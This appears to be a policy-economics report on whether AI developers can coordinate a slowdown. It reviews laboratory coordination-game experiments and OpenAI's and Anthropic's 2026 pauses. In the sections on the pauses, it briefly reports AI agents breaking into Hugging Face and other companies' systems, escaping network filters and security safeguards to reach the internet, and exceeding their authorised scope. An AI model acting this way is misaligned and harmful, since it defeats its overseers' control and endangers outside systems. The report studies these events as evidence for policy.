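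On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it leaves λ and t largely unchanged. The auditor may be the most useful part for coordination, if rivals come to trust what a company reports about its own models.

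Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called for binding rules on 9 September. A federal law could penalise continued development or let the government slow all American developers together, but a law that only required tests and disclosure would mainly change what companies know about one another.

The United States and China also began to set up direct communication about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September a line of communication for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

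An incident channel gives both governments some of the same evidence, which has the same mixed effects as any shared report. The channel could also reduce the fear that Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe, if each side learned early that an alarming event at the other's laboratories was an accident and not the start of a sprint. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either government to slowing down, so each would still have to judge what the other would do if the warning signs became strong.

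## What laboratory experiments found

Economists have tested several of these predictions by paying students to play the games. A player usually chooses between a sure payment and a risky option that pays more if enough others also choose it. The risky option corresponds to slowing and the sure payment to continuing. Most of the experiments use a number that is high when conditions favour the risky option, whereas a high θ in this report favours continuing. In these games, a player with a low threshold is therefore more willing to slow.

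### Do people use thresholds?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested Morris and Shin's currency model on groups of 15 students. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives the full design. In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students took part in 25 sessions and made 160 choices per session. For each choice, a computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90, and students chose between a sure option and a risky one. The sure option paid 20 or 50, and the risky one paid Y if enough of the 15 chose it. The number of students needed fell as Y rose, and at Y = 50 it was five in some sessions and eight in others. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 of it.

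Among students new to the game, about 92% of strategies were consistent with a threshold and avoided choices that were worse whatever the others did. On average, 11 of 15 students played this way in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four. The table compares the thresholds that theory predicts for private signals with the values of Y at which groups began to succeed.

| Sure payment | Needed at Y = 50 | Predicted threshold | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y known to all |
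|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Theory puts the four games in the right order but is much too pessimistic when the sure payment is 50. In the last row, students with private signals gave up a sure 50 for a chance at about 55, equivalent to a cost of slowing of t = 0.91. They succeeded when seven of the 15 had to join, although the formula for equal developers in "What changes when there are only a few developers" predicts success at that cost only if at most two must join. In the second row, t is about 0.45 and groups succeeded when nine had to join, as the formula predicts.

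Public information did less harm than theory allows. Groups in which everyone saw Y settled on stable thresholds, about 2.5 points lower than with private signals, and their success was at least as predictable. Their behaviour could have been erratic because several equilibria were possible. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) also found fairly predictable behaviour in one-shot coordination games with several equilibria.

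This is encouraging for companies that share evidence, but the public number in these sessions was always correct. A shared report about AI could be wrong, and people may trust it too much. In a 2006 experiment by Camille Cornand, players with one private and one public signal relied more on the public one.

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) studied pairs instead of large groups. Students played 50 rounds in 22 separate groups of eight, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The safe option paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and the risky one paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. In the sessions with private information, each player's signal narrowed X to two or three neighbouring values.

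The theory predicts that players with such signals always choose the safe option. At X = 90, the safe option is better whatever the partner does, and four steps of elimination show that it is the best choice at every other signal too. Students who received the signal that most favoured the risky option took about 30 rounds to learn to avoid that option, and by the final rounds they chose it only 12% of the time. When both players knew that X was 50, they chose the risky option 62% of the time over the whole experiment.

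A second version cut the difference in expected payoff between the two options to 40% of its earlier size. In this version, a player who stayed safe also earned more if the partner took the risk, which resembles free-riding. The theory still predicts that everyone stays safe, but with private signals, only four of eight groups ended up staying safe after the most favourable signal. Two groups always took the risk, and the other two took it about 60% and 66% of the time.

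Nothing in the students' comments suggested that they had worked through the chain of eliminations. They seemed to avoid the risky option because they had tried it and earned nothing. Their behaviour therefore depended on how bad a failure had been, whereas in the theory it depends only on how confident a player must be to choose that option.

### Pairs and larger groups

The section "What changes when there are only a few developers" gave the limit t < 1/N for a slowdown that needs every developer. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment with much the same structure. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns more when the lowest number in the group is higher, but for a given lowest number, a player earns less the higher its own number is. Everyone does best if all choose 7, but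 all choosing the same lower number is also an equilibrium.

A player gains from raising their number by one step only if nobody else stays lower, so the ratio of a step's cost to its benefit corresponds to t. By the 1/N rule, this ratio can be as high as 0.5 for two players but only about 0.07 for 15.

According to Heinemann and colleagues' summary of the results, pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reached it only if they had already coordinated well in another version of the game.

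The direction fits the theory, but the importance of earlier success doesn't, because players in the theory can choose without any history of play. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, argues that the standard ways of choosing between equilibria don't explain these patterns. He attributes them to players being unsure what others will do and adapting as they go. On that view, a group's first few attempts matter a great deal.

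The comparison also doesn't show how quickly coordination gets worse as groups grow from two members to 14, and the five leading American AI developers fall within that range.

Players may also behave differently when they don't know how many others there are. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Ioannou and Makris (2019) found that uncertainty about the number of players affected behaviour more than private noise about the state did. The leading companies know who their main rivals are, but they might hesitate more to slow down if they suspected that a secret government programme or an unnoticed foreign laboratory also had to slow.

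### One large player

*Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises* (Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa, 2009) reports the closest test of the model in "How much one large developer adds when all decide at once". The details below come from the 2005 working paper of the same title.

At Waseda University in Tokyo, 70 students each made 50 choices in a game with a large player and 50 in a game without one. In the game without a large player, ten students had one unit of weight each. In the game with one, four students had one unit each and a fifth had six, so λ was 0.6. The sure option paid 10 yen and the risky option paid 30 yen if it succeeded, so t was one third. Private signals were within 10 points of the true state, and each four-point rise in the state lowered the weight required for success by one unit out of ten.

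The paper estimates how a student's chance of taking the risk depended on their signal and role. One can use these estimates to calculate the signal at which each kind of player took the risk half the time, and the share of total weight required if that signal was correct.

| Player | Signal at which half took the risk | Required share at that signal |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no large player present | 57.7 | 0.56 |
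| Small, large player present | 51.5 | 0.71 |
| Large | 47.6 | 0.81 |

As Corsetti and colleagues predict, small players were bolder when a large player was present, accepting a required share about 0.15 higher. This roughly matches the predicted size effect λt, which would be 0.20 here for a very well-informed large player and slightly less for one that knows no more than the rest. Without a large player, though, the students were more cautious than theory predicts for ten equal players with this cost, who should manage a required share of 0.70.

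Several features of the experiment weaken this support. The games with a large player had five people instead of ten, so part of the effect may come from having fewer people to coordinate. The statistical tests use 7,000 choices by 70 students who played with one another, so the choices are not independent. The paper mentions no correction for this, and the results are probably less certain than they look. An earlier trial by the same team, *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator* (2005), only partly supported the theory and led them to adjust the design.

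The large player's effect also depended on the order of the games. When the large player joined in the second half, the small players' switching point fell by about eight points. When it was present only in the first half, the difference between the two games was only about three points. Arikawa and colleagues suggest that money won in the first half made students bolder in the second. If so, this boldness exaggerated the large player's effect when it joined second and hid part of the effect when it played first, so the true effect is between the two figures. A company's rise to dominance might similarly embolden others more than its decline would discourage them, but the difference could equally be a result of how the experiment was set up.

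These results concern only the large player's size. Its signal was no more precise than anyone else's, so the experiment didn't test the information effect. An earlier experiment, in which players could attack a weakening currency at any time, did vary the large player's information. Attacks were more successful when there was a large speculator, but making that speculator larger or better informed didn't significantly increase its influence. This is evidence against a strong information effect, though players moved in continuous time and could sometimes see the total position against the currency, neither of which is possible in Corsetti and colleagues' simultaneous-move model.

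### More precise information for everyone

The section "How unequal information among developers changes the outcome" relied on the idea that players remain unsure of one another even when they know the state almost exactly. Szkup and Trevino (2020) tested that idea directly in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* and found the opposite of what the theory predicts.

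In their experiment, 202 students at New York University played 50 rounds in pairs. The safe option paid nothing, and the risky one cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded, so a high θ favours taking the risk in this game. When θ was between 0 and 100, the risky option succeeded only if both players took it. Above 100, one player could succeed alone. θ was normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and students saw it either exactly or with normal noise of 1, 10 or 20. In some sessions, they also had to report their beliefs about θ and their partner's choice.

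| Noise in private signals | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when students stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Several equilibria | 21.1 | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

In theory, players with noisy signals rely on their prior belief that θ is around 50, which makes the risk look worthwhile. As signals improve, players rely less on the prior and worry more about what the other player will do, so the threshold rises towards 36, the risk-dominant level. But students with precise signals set lower thresholds, close to 18, where the risk becomes worthwhile if both players take it.

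Students with noise of 1 took the risk at costs equivalent to a t of about 0.66, above the limit of 0.5 for two equal developers. In the sessions where students stated their beliefs, the figure was up to about 0.94. Students with noise of 1 earned 34.5 per round on average, more than the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Students with noise of 20 earned slightly less than the theory predicts.

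The students' stated beliefs suggest an explanation. Students with precise signals estimated θ well but thought their partners were more likely to take the risk than theory implies. Those with noisy signals thought their partners were less likely to take it than theory implies. Both groups were close to right about what the others did. Szkup and Trevino call these departures from the theory sentiments and argue that people confuse uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about each other. Students with precise signals seem to have assumed that their partners would also know what to do.

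If AI companies think in the same way, better measurement of self-accelerating progress would help them coordinate more than the global game predicts. Poor evidence would make coordination harder, because they would be unsure both of the danger and of what their rivals would do.

This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment of Cabrales and colleagues, where pairs with private signals learned not to take a risk equivalent to a t of 0.625. Changing partners each round doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Szkup and Trevino got similar results when they changed partners. The extreme states may explain it. In the New York game, the risky option sometimes succeeded even if only one player chose it, so students could learn that it paid off. In the game of Cabrales and colleagues, the only extreme state favoured the safe option. In the theory, it doesn't matter how near the extreme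 states are, but people who learn from experience may respond to the ones they encounter. For AI, the harder extreme to imagine is one in which a company gains by slowing alone, so the more pessimistic experiment, that of Cabrales and colleagues, may be the better guide.

Neither experiment gave one player better information than the other. The nearest evidence comes from *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, in which Szkup and Trevino let students pay for more precise signals. Those who chose high precision set lower thresholds than theory predicts and were more predictable. In Corsetti and colleagues' model, a well-informed large developer is useful because it is predictable. However, the students who chose high precision may already have been more careful players, so better information may not have caused the difference.

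### Moving first

An early move gives others evidence about the state and removes their doubt about what the first mover will do (see "What a visible first move by the largest developer does"). Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014) call these the learning effect and the complementarity effect in *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*. In their global game, two players choose when to decide whether to invest. A player who is confident enough invests at once, and this may persuade the other to invest when they would otherwise have stayed out.

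The 2011 version of the paper, by Brindisi and Hyndman, reports that students were significantly better off when they could choose their timing than when both had to decide at the same time. The learning effect influenced them more than the complementarity effect. This suggests that rivals would respond mainly to what they learned about the danger from a company's pause.

People may also hesitate to go first. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports an experiment with two competing firms that had different costs. Each firm could set its price early, for the other to see and respond to, or wait. In theory, both firms do better if one leads and the other follows, and the lower-cost firm is the natural leader. Low-cost firms did lead more often, but the most common outcome was that both firms waited. Only 40% to 57% of choices fitted an equilibrium, depending on the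 version of the game. The game was about prices, not a shared danger, but the result supports the earlier worry that two similar AI companies might each wait for the other.

Players often wait even when they have nothing to coordinate. In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, one of two players could delay a risky choice to see what the other did, and players did delay.

Results can also be more extreme when players see each other's moves. Cabrales and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels in which players moved one after another. Outcomes clustered at two extremes, as their model predicted. If a company paused publicly, therefore, most of its rivals might join or hardly any might, with partial success less likely.

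### From students to AI companies

The sums were small. Students in Frankfurt earned about 17 to 22 euros on average, and those in Tokyo chose between 10 yen and a chance of 30. Larger sums might make players more cautious or make them think harder. The second version of Cabrales and colleagues' game shows that payoff differences can matter even when the theory treats two games as equivalent, so the same thresholds may not apply when billions of dollars are at stake.

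Practice may matter more, because students made dozens of choices and adjusted after seeing the results. AI companies can't attempt a slowdown 30 times to learn from their failures, so the early rounds may be the better comparison. In those rounds, most students already used thresholds, but pairs in the Cabrales experiment were far from the outcome that theory predicts. Companies do have analysts who can work through a problem that most students solve by trial and error, but this helps only if a company also expects its rivals to reason that way.

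Experts would still face uncertainties that the students didn't. The students knew the payoffs, the number of players and how the computer drew the signals. A developer has to guess its rivals' costs and even its own. A company's executives, investors and researchers may also disagree about what the evidence means, so its choice could be less predictable than an individual's.

Some differences could make coordination easier for AI companies than for the students in the currency experiments. The students couldn't talk, whereas developers can discuss their evidence, make promises and invite outside inspection. The students were also mostly strangers, while the people who run AI companies have dealt with one another for years and expect to continue. A company that abandons a joint slowdown can therefore expect to lose trust or future cooperation.

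But a long history can also make it harder for leading AI companies to coordinate. In van Huyck and colleagues' game, large groups coordinated well only after they had done so before. In Heinemann and colleagues' currency experiments, students who had first played the version with a sure payment of 50, where they coordinated close to the best threshold, were about five points bolder in the next version. These companies have far more experience of racing than of slowing down together, and their first serious attempt to coordinate would probably shape what they expected of each other in the next.

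## Whether rivals followed when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed first

OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly slowed part of their frontier work in 2026, and their rivals had time to respond. This allows a rough test of the prediction that a visible first move makes other developers more willing to slow down.

### What would count as following

A rival counts as having followed if it made a real sacrifice by slowing its frontier development, did so after learning of the first move, and would probably not have done so otherwise. Agreeing in public isn't enough, because it requires almost no sacrifice. Neither is admitting outside evaluators, because a company can do that and keep racing. A delayed release is weaker evidence than delayed training, because the developer can still use the finished model to help build the next one.

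The hardest part is judging whether a rival would have slowed anyway. If two companies slow after the same accident, or the second slows after an accident of its own, the first company's example may have made no difference. A rival's failure to slow is also ambiguous, because in the model even a sincere first move doesn't lead the others to slow when the required share is too high.

### What each company slowed

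Anthropic's first pledge, in June, was to slow down only if every rival did the same. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Tech Trenches recalls dismissing this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep. By autumn, Anthropic was slowing part of its work unilaterally, as OpenAI had already done.

| Announced or reported | Company | What slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
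| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given |
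| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days per model |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Both companies paused after a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,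 WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI was therefore responding to failures of its own models, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have in 2025.

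UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the slowdown, and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers make the slowdown harder to undo quickly than if the company had only changed a date.

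The 14-day rule is a smaller concession. If a new frontier model arrives every two months, Anthropic's capability researchers have to work without the newest one for about a quarter of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same rate of release, a model would be out of date, or nearly so, before researchers could use it to build a more capable one.

Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The list includes computing deals worth $500 billion and a team designing Anthropic's own chips. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to China-based companies.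 Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up revenue for safety while preparing to train much larger models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when to start again. Neither guaranteed that its capacity would stay idle for more than a few weeks. In the earlier example of a reversible pause, a 40% chance of a restart cancelled the benefit of going first. Here both companies planned to restart, so under the model their rivals had little reason to follow.

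Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 48% of the five leading American developers' computing power at the end of 2025. The pauses never stopped anything close to that share. Each covered only part of a company's work, and OpenAI was already describing its September pause in the past tense when Amodei published his November essay.

### What rivals did next

Anthropic may have been following OpenAI in August, since it published its list of pauses 13 days after OpenAI announced the first ones. But Anthropic also had enough reason to slow on its own. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had disclosed those hacks in July. Its pauses may also have begun before OpenAI announced any.

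On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others check what Anthropic does but slows nothing, and that the steps that would slow development all depend on someone else.

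The essay was therefore a proposal rather than a first move in the model's sense, but it drew quick replies. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Altman added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the essay may not have changed his mind.

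Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He presented Meta's delay, which was probably costly, as something a company could do without a common slowdown.

OpenAI's broad pause came within two weeks of Altman's reply, but a breach during training explains it more directly than a decision to follow a rival. On 20 September, before the pause, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs evaded a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Altman's public support for pacing may still have made it easier to stop so much work at once instead of only the affected run.

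Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best candidate for a response to a rival, but there is no sign that OpenAI's example influenced it. Within a month of OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. The timing fits, the delay was a real sacrifice, and by Amodei's account Anthropic had no incident of its own to explain it. But Anthropic said it wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Amodei had also argued for slowing before OpenAI paused.

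That disclosure was in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, so rivals could have known about the delay five weeks before Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI responded to the essay within hours with a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

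The statement's one concrete step is to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though rivals could find the figures useful. It announces no new pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the figures won't be easy to compare. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They say its September pause had "a real competitive cost", so by their account OpenAI took a risk without knowing whether any other laboratory would do the same.

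Google kept releasing models, although Hassabis had backed the idea of slowing in January and September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show that Google didn't hold finished models back, but not that it sped up to take advantage, since it had presumably begun training them well before Anthropic disclosed its delay.

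No rival seems to have announced a matching delay by 3 December, only three days after Amodei's second essay but more than five weeks after the prospectus.

An earlier case also suggests that rivals keep advancing. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, which could happen only if others continued to advance. However, Anthropic delayed a release rather than training, so rivals had less reason to see the delay as an invitation to slow.

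### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

A rival could learn little from satellite photographs about whether a developer had slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this to the problem that kept underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which was that other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

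The evaluators Amodei proposes could provide the information from inside the company that is now missing. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, could speak directly to employees, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

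METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest example so far. It ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Rivals seldom get this kind of evidence about self-accelerating progress in another laboratory. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said that what it learned from staff was very hard to interpret.

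In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes both companies' decisions to admit evaluators but says that neither has given them the employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but its funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival about to risk its own position would probably prefer an evaluator it had helped choose, though these ties don't prove that either METR or Accenture is biased.

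To help developers coordinate, evaluators could start by confirming simple facts, such as whether pretraining has begun and which research projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Rivals could then tell whether Anthropic was keeping its word without seeing its methods. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety research ends and capability research begins, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say who will check compliance during those 14 days.

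### Shared incidents and other motives

The pauses came close together partly because the incidents did. Amodei said the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its successors convinced him to call for slowing. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that paused training, are also the ones whose agents caused the best-known incidents. Google and SpaceXAI don't appear to have paused, although their leaders endorsed Amodei's call. If OpenAI's example had been driving the pauses, companies without such incidents should have slowed as well.

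But OpenAI and Anthropic are also widely seen as the leaders, which gives them other reasons to slow. They probably have the most dangerous models, and a company that is ahead can lose a few weeks without falling behind. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that companies slowed because of shared incidents rather than to imitate each other.

Critics see a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day as MSCI added the company to its indexes. Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership on safety. But the risk was real enough for the prospectus to warn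 that safety measures could reduce Anthropic's revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain as preparation for a share sale. It said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If investors reward caution, more companies may be willing to slow, but each pause would be weaker evidence that the company sees a serious danger.

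Amodei expects reputation to make rivals copy good practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This could explain why OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators within a day. A company can match that pledge without falling behind its rivals, which is harder to do with a six-week delay. On the evidence so far, reputation has led companies to promise scrutiny more quickly than it has led them to slow down.

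Both companies may also hope that governments will make every developer slow down. Amodei argues that only a law can make all companies comply, and Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. If a rival expects such a law soon, it has less reason to slow down before the law passes. In September, however, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before addressing safety.

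Opponents suspect that the leaders want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video company, called Amodei's latest plan "Skynet with a press office" and asked who would restrain officials with the power to shut AI down. The suspicion grew in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting became public. The bill would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, and Anthropic later promised to revise it.

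The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public and voters are wary of the industry. Amodei's November proposal would also let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and leave companies liable for harm. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would not be an obvious supporter of either provision.

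Other critics think the companies have done far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, and that even its best practices are inadequate. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi asks how Anthropic would recognise that point, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer. The second question matters more for coordination, because a rival can't tell from a six-week delay whether Anthropic would join a longer one.

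Rivals could also take a pause as a sign of weakness. OpenAI paused because it had failed to contain its own models, and a competitor could conclude that it didn't have the same security problem. One commentator mocked Amodei for demanding limits on self-improving AI just as Google seemed to be achieving it. This interpretation is less plausible for Anthropic because Amodei insists that no incident caused its delay, but rivals have only the company's word for that.

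### How much a few events can establish

The evidence is weak, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a given rival has a 30% chance of taking a costly step within three months anyway, because of shared incidents or other reasons to slow, and that a visible first move, if it works, raises this chance to 50%. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that first moves have this effect should lower it only to 42% if the rival takes no costly step, and raise it to 63% if the rival takes one.

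Counting more rivals adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same news, governments and investors influence all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also responded to each other repeatedly, so it is hard to say which move came first. A rival might also have slowed without announcing it. For example, if Google had put off a training run this autumn for safety reasons, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

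Anthropic must decide in January whether to start pretraining or extend its delay, and its choice could provide better evidence. If it extended the delay for several months and let evaluators confirm it, rivals would have a much clearer first move to respond to. A matching delay by Google would then be hard to attribute to an accident of its own, especially if Google said it had been waiting for someone else to go first.
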